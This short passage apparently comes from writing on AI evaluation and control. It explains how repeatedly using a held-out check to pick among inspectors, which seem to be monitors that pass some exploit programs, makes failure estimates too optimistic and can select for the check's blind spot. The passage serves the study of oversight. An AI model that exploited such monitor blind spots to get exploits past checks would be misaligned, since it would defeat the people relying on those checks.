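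A held-out check loses its value once people use it to make choices. Suppose a designer tries ten equally good inspectors, so that 10% of the programs each one passes are exploits. The designer runs the hidden check on 100 of these programs from each inspector and keeps the inspector with the fewest failures. By luck alone, the chosen inspector will show a failure rate of about 5%. A new sample of programs would correct that estimate. But if the hidden check has a blind spot, the designer has begun to select for it, and only a third check that nobody has used could reveal this.
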